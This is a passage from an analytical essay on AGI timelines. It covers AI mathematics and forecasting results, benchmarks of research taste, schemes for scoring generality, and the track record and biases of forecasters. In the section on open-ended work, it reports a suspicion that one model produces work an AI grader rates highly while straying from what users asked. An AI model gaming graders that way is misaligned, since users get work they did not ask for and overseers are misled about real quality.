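The mathematical results are harder to attribute to practice, since nobody could train a model on the answer to an open problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The original proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

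Alpöge directed the approach until, as quoted in Mowshowitz's article on the proof, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof does not show that AI could have found all of it alone. But it does refute the idea that AI can only solve problems that are easy or that few people had tried, because mathematicians had been trying to prove this result for 167 years.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a checker can reject a bad step at once and the system can try again any number of times. Forecasting questions, such as those about an election or a central bank, involve messy evidence and answers that nobody can look up. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. Its *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26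 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

That is some of the best evidence that AI's judgement is improving outside mathematics and code. But the questions had to be precise enough to settle within months. Somebody else also chose them, so the evidence doesn't show whether AI can decide which questions are worth asking, which is a different and often more valuable skill.

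Physical work is furthest from what language models were built for. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested how well several models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. That failure rate would be too high for a warehouse worker, and the simulation leaves out many of the accidents that can happen to a real robot. Still, it is surprising that a general-purpose language model can do this at all. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so the result matters more for the claim that AI's abilities are broad than for the panel's 2050 date.

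### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI on judging research proposals, a task that no program can score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly and the scores were at least two points apart out of five. The AI had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

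The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An estimated 77% of researchers' own choices agreed with the test's answers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at long practical tasks. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models also scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

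With 92 pairs, the scores have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's lead over chance is barely more than luck could explain, and a score slightly below chance means little. The 77% is also an estimate. Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people because, for many pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had rated both proposals. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%. Even so, the scores show no clear improvement on this task over a year in which models improved enormously at mathematics and programming.

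Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one sticks to it. A researcher might prefer a more interesting proposal that strays from the question.

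A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had a proper chance, because the people spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little reasoning and could not search the web. The objection is fair, and a test with a day per proposal might give different results. But the researchers reached considerable agreement under the same time pressure.

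Other evidence suggests that models have some research taste. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra holds the record on TasteVal, although the same model scored below chance on another test of taste. TasteVal is meant to measure taste in experiments, but it may be closer to a test of experimental design, and some answers may have leaked into the training data. In August, Import AI (2026) described early signs of taste in Faraday, a fairly small model that the startup Inherent trained to direct a larger model's research. Perhaps "research taste" covers several skills, and models have learned the ones that an experiment can score. This matters a great deal for the AI Futures Model, because its fastest scenarios depend on taste.

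### Two schemes for scoring generality

To say whether such uneven results add up to AGI, one needs a rule for adding them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers, and compare it with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
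| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper, rates AI systems by how well they perform compared with humans. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper placed ChatGPT at level 1, which means it performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better.

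Under this scheme, AI's results in 2026 fall at widely different levels. AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which is level 5. It forecasts about as well as professionals, but it judges safety research worse than the typical experienced researcher, which is below level 2. The overall level depends on which tasks are included and how many of them count as "most", and Morris and colleagues did not specify either.

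*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a single number instead. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities out of ten points each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how human abilities correlate. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine points for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and six for hearing. It scored four each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, three for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories.

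The equal weights are a choice, and nothing in the psychology requires them. The same ten scores can be combined in other ways:

| How the ten scores count | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Equally | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning make up 80% | 79% |
| The three memory abilities make up 60% | 44% |
| Geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero | 0% |

Someone hiring a tutor might choose weights like those in the second row, and someone looking for a colleague who can learn the job might choose the third. The last row uses a geometric mean, which treats the abilities as links in a chain, as Ege Erdil does when he thinks about automation. An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. It would give 90% to a system with full marks for nine abilities and nothing for the tenth, while the geometric mean would give it zero.

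The scheme also cannot measure ability beyond that of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The scheme is therefore a poor way to track the most impressive progress of 2026, but it is useful for showing that the progress was uneven across human abilities.

### The claim that AGI is already here

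In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks arguing that AI already has human-level general intelligence. The four work on philosophy, machine learning and linguistics at the University of California San Diego. Their strongest argument, as Johnson describes it for the university, is that language models should be held to the same standard as people. We say that people have general intelligence although no person can do everything, everyone makes mistakes, and hardly anyone makes a revolutionary discovery. They argue that a language model therefore shouldn't be denied general intelligence because it makes things up or lacks expertise in some area. They also argue that a body isn't necessary, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

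They sort the evidence into three tiers, much as one would with a person: adequate conversation, then olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They thought AI had passed the first two and that general intelligence did not require the third. Since then AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so even the third tier no longer looks out of reach.

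Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this argument mistakes performance for the ability it is supposed to indicate. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people. In a study of how people and language models rate news sources, the two often gave the same ratings but arrived at them differently. When the evidence was thin, people hedged or declined to judge, while the models still gave confident answers. Comparing only the ratings would miss this difference in how they were reached, which could matter a lot in other cases.

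They also argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar surroundings, and that economic definitions and benchmark scores have diluted that meaning. Part of their case now looks weaker. They dismissed AI's proofs of open problems as rapid recombination of known techniques on often obscure questions, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. At least one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, was also designed to test adaptation to unfamiliar surroundings. Their point about reliability in ordinary use has held up better. Mowshowitz, who already considers AI powerful, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted.

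*The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, in Tech Policy Press, replies differently, accepting that the models do things but objecting that the word "intelligence" suggests a humanlike process. For forecasting, this matters only if the process affects the results. A machine that did every office job by a process unlike ours would still meet LEAP's definition, but it would also be more likely to fail in ways that tests made for humans were not designed to catch.

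OpenAI has been more careful than the headlines about it. When it released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that it was not unreasonable to think we are now in the AGI era, and welcomed people to it. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that this is a claim about how people will look back on the moment, and that OpenAI did not say it had measured AGI and found it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to relying on the 99.9% score because the standard setup gave 62.7%. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because 62.7% was itself an enormous advance and neither score would establish AGI.

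#### Whether there is a threshold at all

Some critics think the dispute has no answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a response to the *Nature* comment, objects mainly to the comment's question rather than its reasoning, and to its treatment of general intelligence and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. People's abilities tend to go together, so it is reasonable to describe a person as generally able, but an AI system can be very strong in one ability and weak in another. A system that can prove a great theorem but cannot reliably tell what its user wants has no human counterpart, and there may be no common scale on which to place it above or below the human level.

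Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are specialised too, and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to think about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that no system can be good at everything, but brains can in principle learn a vast range of things, including chess and aircraft design, which evolution never prepared them for.

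Forecasters don't need the word, even if LeCun is right about it, because they can predict when a system will meet specific criteria. LEAP's definition, for example, sets a percentile, a share of tasks and a cost. The critics' argument does explain why people could still be arguing about AGI long after systems meet some definitions of it.

### More of the same, or something missing

Many people at AI companies think current methods will be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that continual learning, meaning learning while a system is in use, might not be a barrier, because broad training already gives a model more knowledge than any employee has and a long enough context lets it learn the details of a job. The best support for this view is that AI systems have often overcome supposed limits. In March, ARC-AGI-3 was the clearest demonstration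 that AI could not learn unfamiliar things efficiently. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra was doing so with fewer actions than people, and OpenAI credited improvements to existing methods in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

The usual reply is that companies overcome individual limits once there is a test to train against, but the underlying weakness remains. Chollet and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that AI reasoning was still tied to the knowledge covered in training. Most respondents to the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier also doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI. But AI systems tend to overcome the remaining limits quickly, which makes the reply less convincing.

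Others expect to need one or more new ideas, without thinking that researchers must start again:

- Hassabis said in January 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He has named continual learning, better long-term planning and models of the physical world among the things that may be missing.
- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in some ten hours of practice, and nobody knows how to make a machine learn so much from so little. He expected AI that learns like a person in five to 20 years, and said that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.
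- Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents were about a decade away from being good employees, partly because they cannot remember what they are told. By January 2026 he was reporting that agents had gone from writing about a fifth of his code to about four-fifths in a few weeks. That changed his account of programming, but it was not a new date for AGI.

All of these statements were made before GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how its results would affect the forecasts. But the results bear on each of the supposedly missing abilities. GPT-6 Astra built working models of unfamiliar games, learned the games from little experience and kept notes on what it had learned. Supporters of current methods can say that all three abilities appeared within a year.

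But the games test data efficiency and memory only on a small scale. Sutskever's complaint is about how much data it takes to make a competent system, and a model that learns a puzzle in 50 moves may have needed thousands of other games before it could learn that quickly. Frieder's agent keeps its knowledge in files, and the model itself doesn't change. That works for rules that fit in a sentence, but nobody has shown that it works for skills people can't write down, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse.

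### Whether language models are the wrong basis

LeCun, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus and Chollet have all argued that language models leave out something fundamental, though they disagree about what. LeCun's best-known argument is arithmetical. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a small chance *e* of going irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* pieces comes out right with probability

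(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e*, the chance of an error in each piece, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be right only 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never. A 17-million-line proof was possible despite these odds because the errors could be corrected. A model can notice that a line has failed and write another, especially when a checker points it out. The argument still has some force where nothing points out the mistake. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, largely from video, and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds them.

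Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what people would say rather than what will happen. He argued that without a goal, a model has no right or wrong to learn from. AI companies have since relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which gives models goals. Their methods have moved only partway towards what Sutton wanted, because models mostly stop learning once they are released. His statement, like LeCun's, predates the results of autumn 2026.

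Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols, like those in algebra, in addition to the statistical patterns of neural networks. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the positions, lengths and controls in each game, and used it to plan its moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He thought the advance was probably genuine, but said the key question was how robust the ability is, and still expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

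The notation may show that Marcus is right that intelligence requires symbolic reasoning, but it may also be evidence against the claim that language models can't develop it. If training a language model produces symbolic reasoning, there is less need for a different kind of system. As Marcus complains, OpenAI has published too little about how GPT-6 Astra works for anyone to be sure that its training did this.

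Chollet's position has also moved, if ARC Prize speaks for him. His January report stressed how much AI's reasoning depended on its training data. ARC Prize's September analysis, which Chollet reviewed, called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

#### A proof that learning human-like thought is intractable

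Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that no method of learning from data could produce human-like cognition in any practical amount of time. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. *Make the task easy.* An engineer can draw as many fair samples of human behaviour as there is time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented.
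2. *Ask for very little.* The resulting program only has to choose fitting behaviour slightly more often than chance.
3. *Compare it with a problem known to be hard.* Given samples of questions and answers, decide whether some short program gets every answer right or whether no short program does noticeably better than guessing. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has ever found one.
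4. *Connect the two.* An engineer with a fast learning method could run it on the samples and test the program that comes out. If it beat chance, a perfect short program would exist, and if not, there would be none. The learning method would thus have solved the hard problem.

The argument assumes, as nearly all computer scientists believe, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for methods that use random numbers. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI that seems human-like must be a poor imitation, and that more computing power will not help much, because the resources required grow explosively with the complexity of the situations.

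*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy, raises a serious objection to the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. Step 4 shows that no fast method can learn from *every* possible collection of situations and behaviours. Human behaviour is one particular collection, or a narrow family of them, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones. It might have a lot of structure that makes it easier to learn. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that the definition includes hard cases. It would also require accounting for each learning method's biases towards certain patterns, which may happen to suit the patterns in human behaviour.

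Worst-case results of this kind are often a poor guide to practice. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet companies plan very good routes every day. If the proof worked without any facts about human behaviour, it would seem also to rule out learning to translate between languages, which machines now do well. The argument does show that no learning method can work on everything, so anyone who expects AI to learn human abilities assumes that those abilities have learnable structure. Progress over the past few years suggests that many of them do.

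### From checkable answers to open-ended work

Most of the people in this dispute could agree that AI in December 2026 is superhuman at some problems whose answers can be checked, learns small unfamiliar systems quickly, and performs unevenly when nobody can say exactly what a good answer looks like. They disagree about whether this unevenness will shrink as earlier weaknesses did.

The two views assume different things about what training has produced. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's research, contrasts the hypothesis that a model's general reasoning is a fairly compact "core" with the alternative that it is a large collection of heuristics and memorised facts. If there is a core, practice at proofs and programs strengthens reasoning that the model also uses to write a business plan, so open-ended work should improve without direct training. Otherwise, each field needs its own practice,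 and fields without a way of scoring it will fall behind. The review found the core hypothesis plausible but left the question open.

Two Anthropic results from August 2026 show how sharply AI ability can vary within a single profession. In one project, AI agents worked on ten failings of language models, such as deception and sycophancy, that existing tests can measure. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help. In the other project, TASTE, models could hardly tell which safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

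The two results may mean that AI does research well when it gets a score and badly when it doesn't. But TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and if human ideas added nothing in the other project, researchers' preferences may be a poor guide to what works. A better test would carry out both proposals in each pair, see which produced more, and judge both people's and AI's choices against that outcome. This would be expensive, though less so as AI takes over running experiments.

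Forecasting suggests how AI could improve at open-ended work if the results could be scored. It requires judgement about messy situations, but each forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. Bots went from 20 points behind professional forecasters to level with them in about a year. Much other open-ended work also eventually produces a result that can be checked, such as whether an experiment succeeds or a product sells. On this view, AI could learn judgement from outcomes wherever they arrive quickly enough and in sufficient numbers.

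When outcomes take years to appear, companies will be tempted to use a substitute measure, such as a grade from another AI. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra already shows the drawback, since it seems very good at producing work an AI grader would rate highly but often strays from what the user asked for. Such a measure could make AI look better at open-ended work for some time before anyone found out whether it had improved.

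## How earlier forecasts turned out and what biases the forecasters

Test scores can mislead, so readers have to rely partly on the forecasters' judgement. Their past forecasts are some evidence of how good that judgement is, and these have included both kinds of error: some predicted progress too early and others too late.

### Forecasts that were too early

Predictions of machines as capable as people are nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Five years later, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both predictions were wrong by decades. They show that even leading researchers can be badly overconfident, but Simon and Minsky had hardly any measured trends to extend,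 while today's forecasters have many.

The deadlines for more recent predictions have also passed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that after a year it "may" be writing practically all of it. Fortune (2025) quoted the second prediction correctly but left out the "may" in a picture caption, where it reported Amodei as saying that AI would write all code within a year.

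Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but the most charitable interpretation is that he meant Anthropic's. About seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around half of the code the company merged, and perhaps close to 90% counting throwaway scripts. Anthropic reported more than 80% for May 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus gives more than 90% for September. If these figures measure the same thing, Anthropic probably passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction, two to three times the longest period Amodei had allowed.

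The milestone of AI writing 90% of code also doesn't show that AI has taken over nine-tenths of what programmers used to do. Europa Press reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Once the total has grown more than tenfold, engineers can write as much code by hand as before and still account for under 10% of it.

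Elon Musk said in spring 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, marks his as missed. "Smarter" has no agreed test, but the verdict seems right, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories when Hendrycks and colleagues graded it in autumn 2025.

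Some of the site's other verdicts depend heavily on its interpretation of the forecast. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. The site calls this a miss, though a forecast that something may happen is hard to get wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The site counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The growth shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether software can read a scan better than a radiologist.

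By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts and found only one correct. It deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be the boldest, so this result is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true.

### Forecasts that were too late

The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had publicly disagreed with Paul Christiano about it. But Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so neither had clearly predicted it.

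Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament were even more doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
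| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the olympiad result alone would be weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four surprises are stronger evidence, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The same forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so general caution about technology does not explain the mistake. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

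AI researchers have also underestimated the pace of progress. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in a large 2022 survey did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could arguably do so by 2023. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in that survey to 2047 in the next one, a year later. The shift was so large that the earlier estimate probably had little basis.

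LEAP's panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026. When its survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be at the end of the year, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the rate in METR's original data. METR had already reported a doubling time closer to four months, which would have given about 6.4 hours. The experts may have doubted that the faster rate would last, or may not have known about it.

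Their longer forecast also looks too late. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. If the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons is the same as Claude Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon was already almost eight hours in September 2026.

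### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

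| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Growing throughout 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had originally thought it was at the start |

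The 65% figure depends on the averaging method, and other methods gave results from 58% to 84%. The choice of comparison also matters for time horizons. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published a spreadsheet that lets others check their grades. They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace. For example, the scenario predicted AI assistants that could order a meal or update a budget but would struggle to attract many users. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, fitted that description well. Naam judged the scenario much more harshly, comparing its time horizons with those for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

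In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, by the same calculation, it would happen between roughly August 2027 and November 2028. But in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push it back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

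Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this speedup had been one of the measures running behind. Either it grew enormously in nine months or at least one of the two estimates is very inaccurate.

Actual progress at 65 or 75% of the scenario's pace is a respectable result for the forecast, especially as its authors had suggested that the scenario was faster than most plausible futures. But the graded predictions are about 2025, before the scenario's most disputed events, so they provide almost no evidence about whether automated researchers would soon produce superintelligence.

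### From benchmark forecasts to AGI

The 2022 tournament gives a more direct reason not to infer too much from a good short-term record. Its organisers hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust by seeing who did best on questions that resolved early. But they found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and views about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

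Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, this result means that a forecaster can score well by extending a trend with little understanding of what drives it.

Forecasting AGI also requires judging what a benchmark trend implies about an AI's ability to do real jobs. Two people can make the same forecast of METR's time horizon in 2030 but disagree about whether an AI with that horizon could do an accountant's job, and no benchmark result before then would show which was right.

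Whether or not superintelligence arrives soon, the outcome would be only moderate evidence about who forecasts well. Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, say 60%. If the explosion happens, Kokotajlo will have given it three times the probability that Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome twice the probability that Kokotajlo did (80% against 40%), and someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should then be about two-thirds confident in Erdil's view.

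Patel also reports their predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo would presumably expect those things too, so if they happen, they will provide little evidence for one view over the other.

### What executives gain from bold dates

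A chief executive who says that AGI is near can attract investors, customers and ambitious staff, and loses little if the date slips. Amodei's later claims about his 90% prediction are some evidence that these incentives affect what executives say. About seven months after making the prediction, he told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and conceded only when pressed that it was true of many teams, not all. Redwood Research was more troubled by this than by the original miss, because Amodei had an incentive to make the prediction look right and progress look fast. An Anthropic employee also repeated the 90% figure at a conference, when the true figure was probably nearer 50%.

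But Anthropic also has a reason to avoid obvious exaggeration, because it wants governments and the public to believe its warnings about AI. Redwood Research says it trusts precise claims in the company's official documents much more than remarks in interviews. A share prospectus should be more reliable still, because investors can sue a company over false statements in one. The 2026 figure of more than 90% comes from a prospectus, in which Anthropic also warns investors that progress could speed up faster than the company can measure it.

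People inside the companies also have better information, since they see new systems months before anyone else. METR's assessment gave some support to what they had been saying, but only about the present. Knowing this year's models well is less help to an executive in predicting when AI will be able to run a hospital.

Another forecast will soon be tested. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research noted that Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, and worried that the company would be slow to admit it if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

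### Who joins, and whom they listen to

People who expect AGI soon have good reason to move to the Bay Area and work on it. If 10% of suitable engineers have short timelines and they are nine times as likely as the others to apply to AI companies, half the applicants will have short timelines, even though none of them has seen anything inside a company. Staff who stop expecting AGI soon may also be more likely to leave.

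The size of this effect is unknown. A company could measure it by asking new recruits for a forecast on their first day and again a year later. If most arrive with short timelines, their agreement mainly reflects who applied, but if their dates move earlier after they start, something they saw or heard at work has probably persuaded them.

Because of selection, the number of believers in Berkeley is poor evidence for the belief, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits. But selection doesn't show that the belief is false either. Epidemiologists worry more about epidemics than other people do, partly because worried people choose the job, and they are still worth listening to.

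Once people have joined, they influence one another. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant admits to expecting superintelligence in decades after talking with some colleagues and in less than ten years after talking with others, including Kokotajlo. This is one unusually candid case, but many people's forecasts probably shift in the same way without their noticing.

Some of this is reasonable, because few people can study chips, algorithms and economics closely enough to make a forecast from scratch, and a friend's argument can be a good one. The same participant also gave other reasons for moving towards shorter timelines, including the release of OpenAI's o1 model and an argument in *AI 2027*. It becomes a problem when an outsider treats each person who has been persuaded as an independent source of evidence.

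### Ten forecasters and one report

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters revised their predictions after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for a defence news site that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that the assessment, taken at face value, was strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. The AI Futures Project relied on the same assessment and used a model of Davidson's as one of its methods, so the two forecasts were not fully independent.

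A simple example shows how little such agreement can add. Suppose that ten forecasters all base their date for automated AI research on one report. A mistake in the report typically throws the date off by 12 months, and it affects all ten equally. Each forecaster also makes an independent error of about 6 months in getting from the report to a date. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the typical error is

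- for one forecaster, √(12² + 6²) = 13.4 months
- for the average of all ten, √(12² + 6²/10) = 12.1 months
- for the average of ten forecasters with the same accuracy but nothing in common, 13.4/√10 = 4.2 months

Averaging the forecasts removes most of the individual errors but leaves the shared error. In this example, ten forecasters together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and the average of a thousand forecasts would still be off by about 12 months.

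Even ten careful readers can't find a mistake in this report the way they might in an ordinary one, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They can check METR's published reasoning and one another's arithmetic, which is useful but reduces only the smaller of the two errors.

Real forecasters also use the models every day and have OpenAI's data, benchmark scores and their own earlier views, so their errors overlap less than in the example. But a second assessment, of a different company and with fewer redactions, would still be more useful than many extra forecasts from people who had read the first one.

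### Do forecasters react more to alarming news?

Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". Some posted that the findings made them feel physically ill. Tadepalli thinks people have given too little weight to evidence in the other direction, such as Google DeepMind's return to the front and OpenAI's much lower estimate of how much AI helps its researchers.

A big reaction to one report doesn't by itself show bias. Suppose a forecaster gives automated AI research a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and sees a one in four chance that the next report will be alarming enough to raise that figure to 80%. The forecaster must then expect to lower it to 40% if the report isn't that alarming, because a quarter of 80 plus three-quarters of 40 is 50. A fair forecaster in this position will usually move slightly towards later dates and occasionally move sharply towards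 earlier ones. A forecaster who reacted sharply to alarming news but didn't make the small adjustments when little happened would be biased.

Several forecasters revised their expectations toward slower progress in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, with AI perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt wrote that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. FutureSearch records that Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to 2029 in August, partly because progress had been slightly slower than he expected. Nikola Jurkovic's median estimate of the wait for AI that could do more than 95% of remote jobs rose from about three years to four.

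This is a good reply to the charge that such forecasters only move their dates in one direction. But the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier three times in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so the run is weak evidence.

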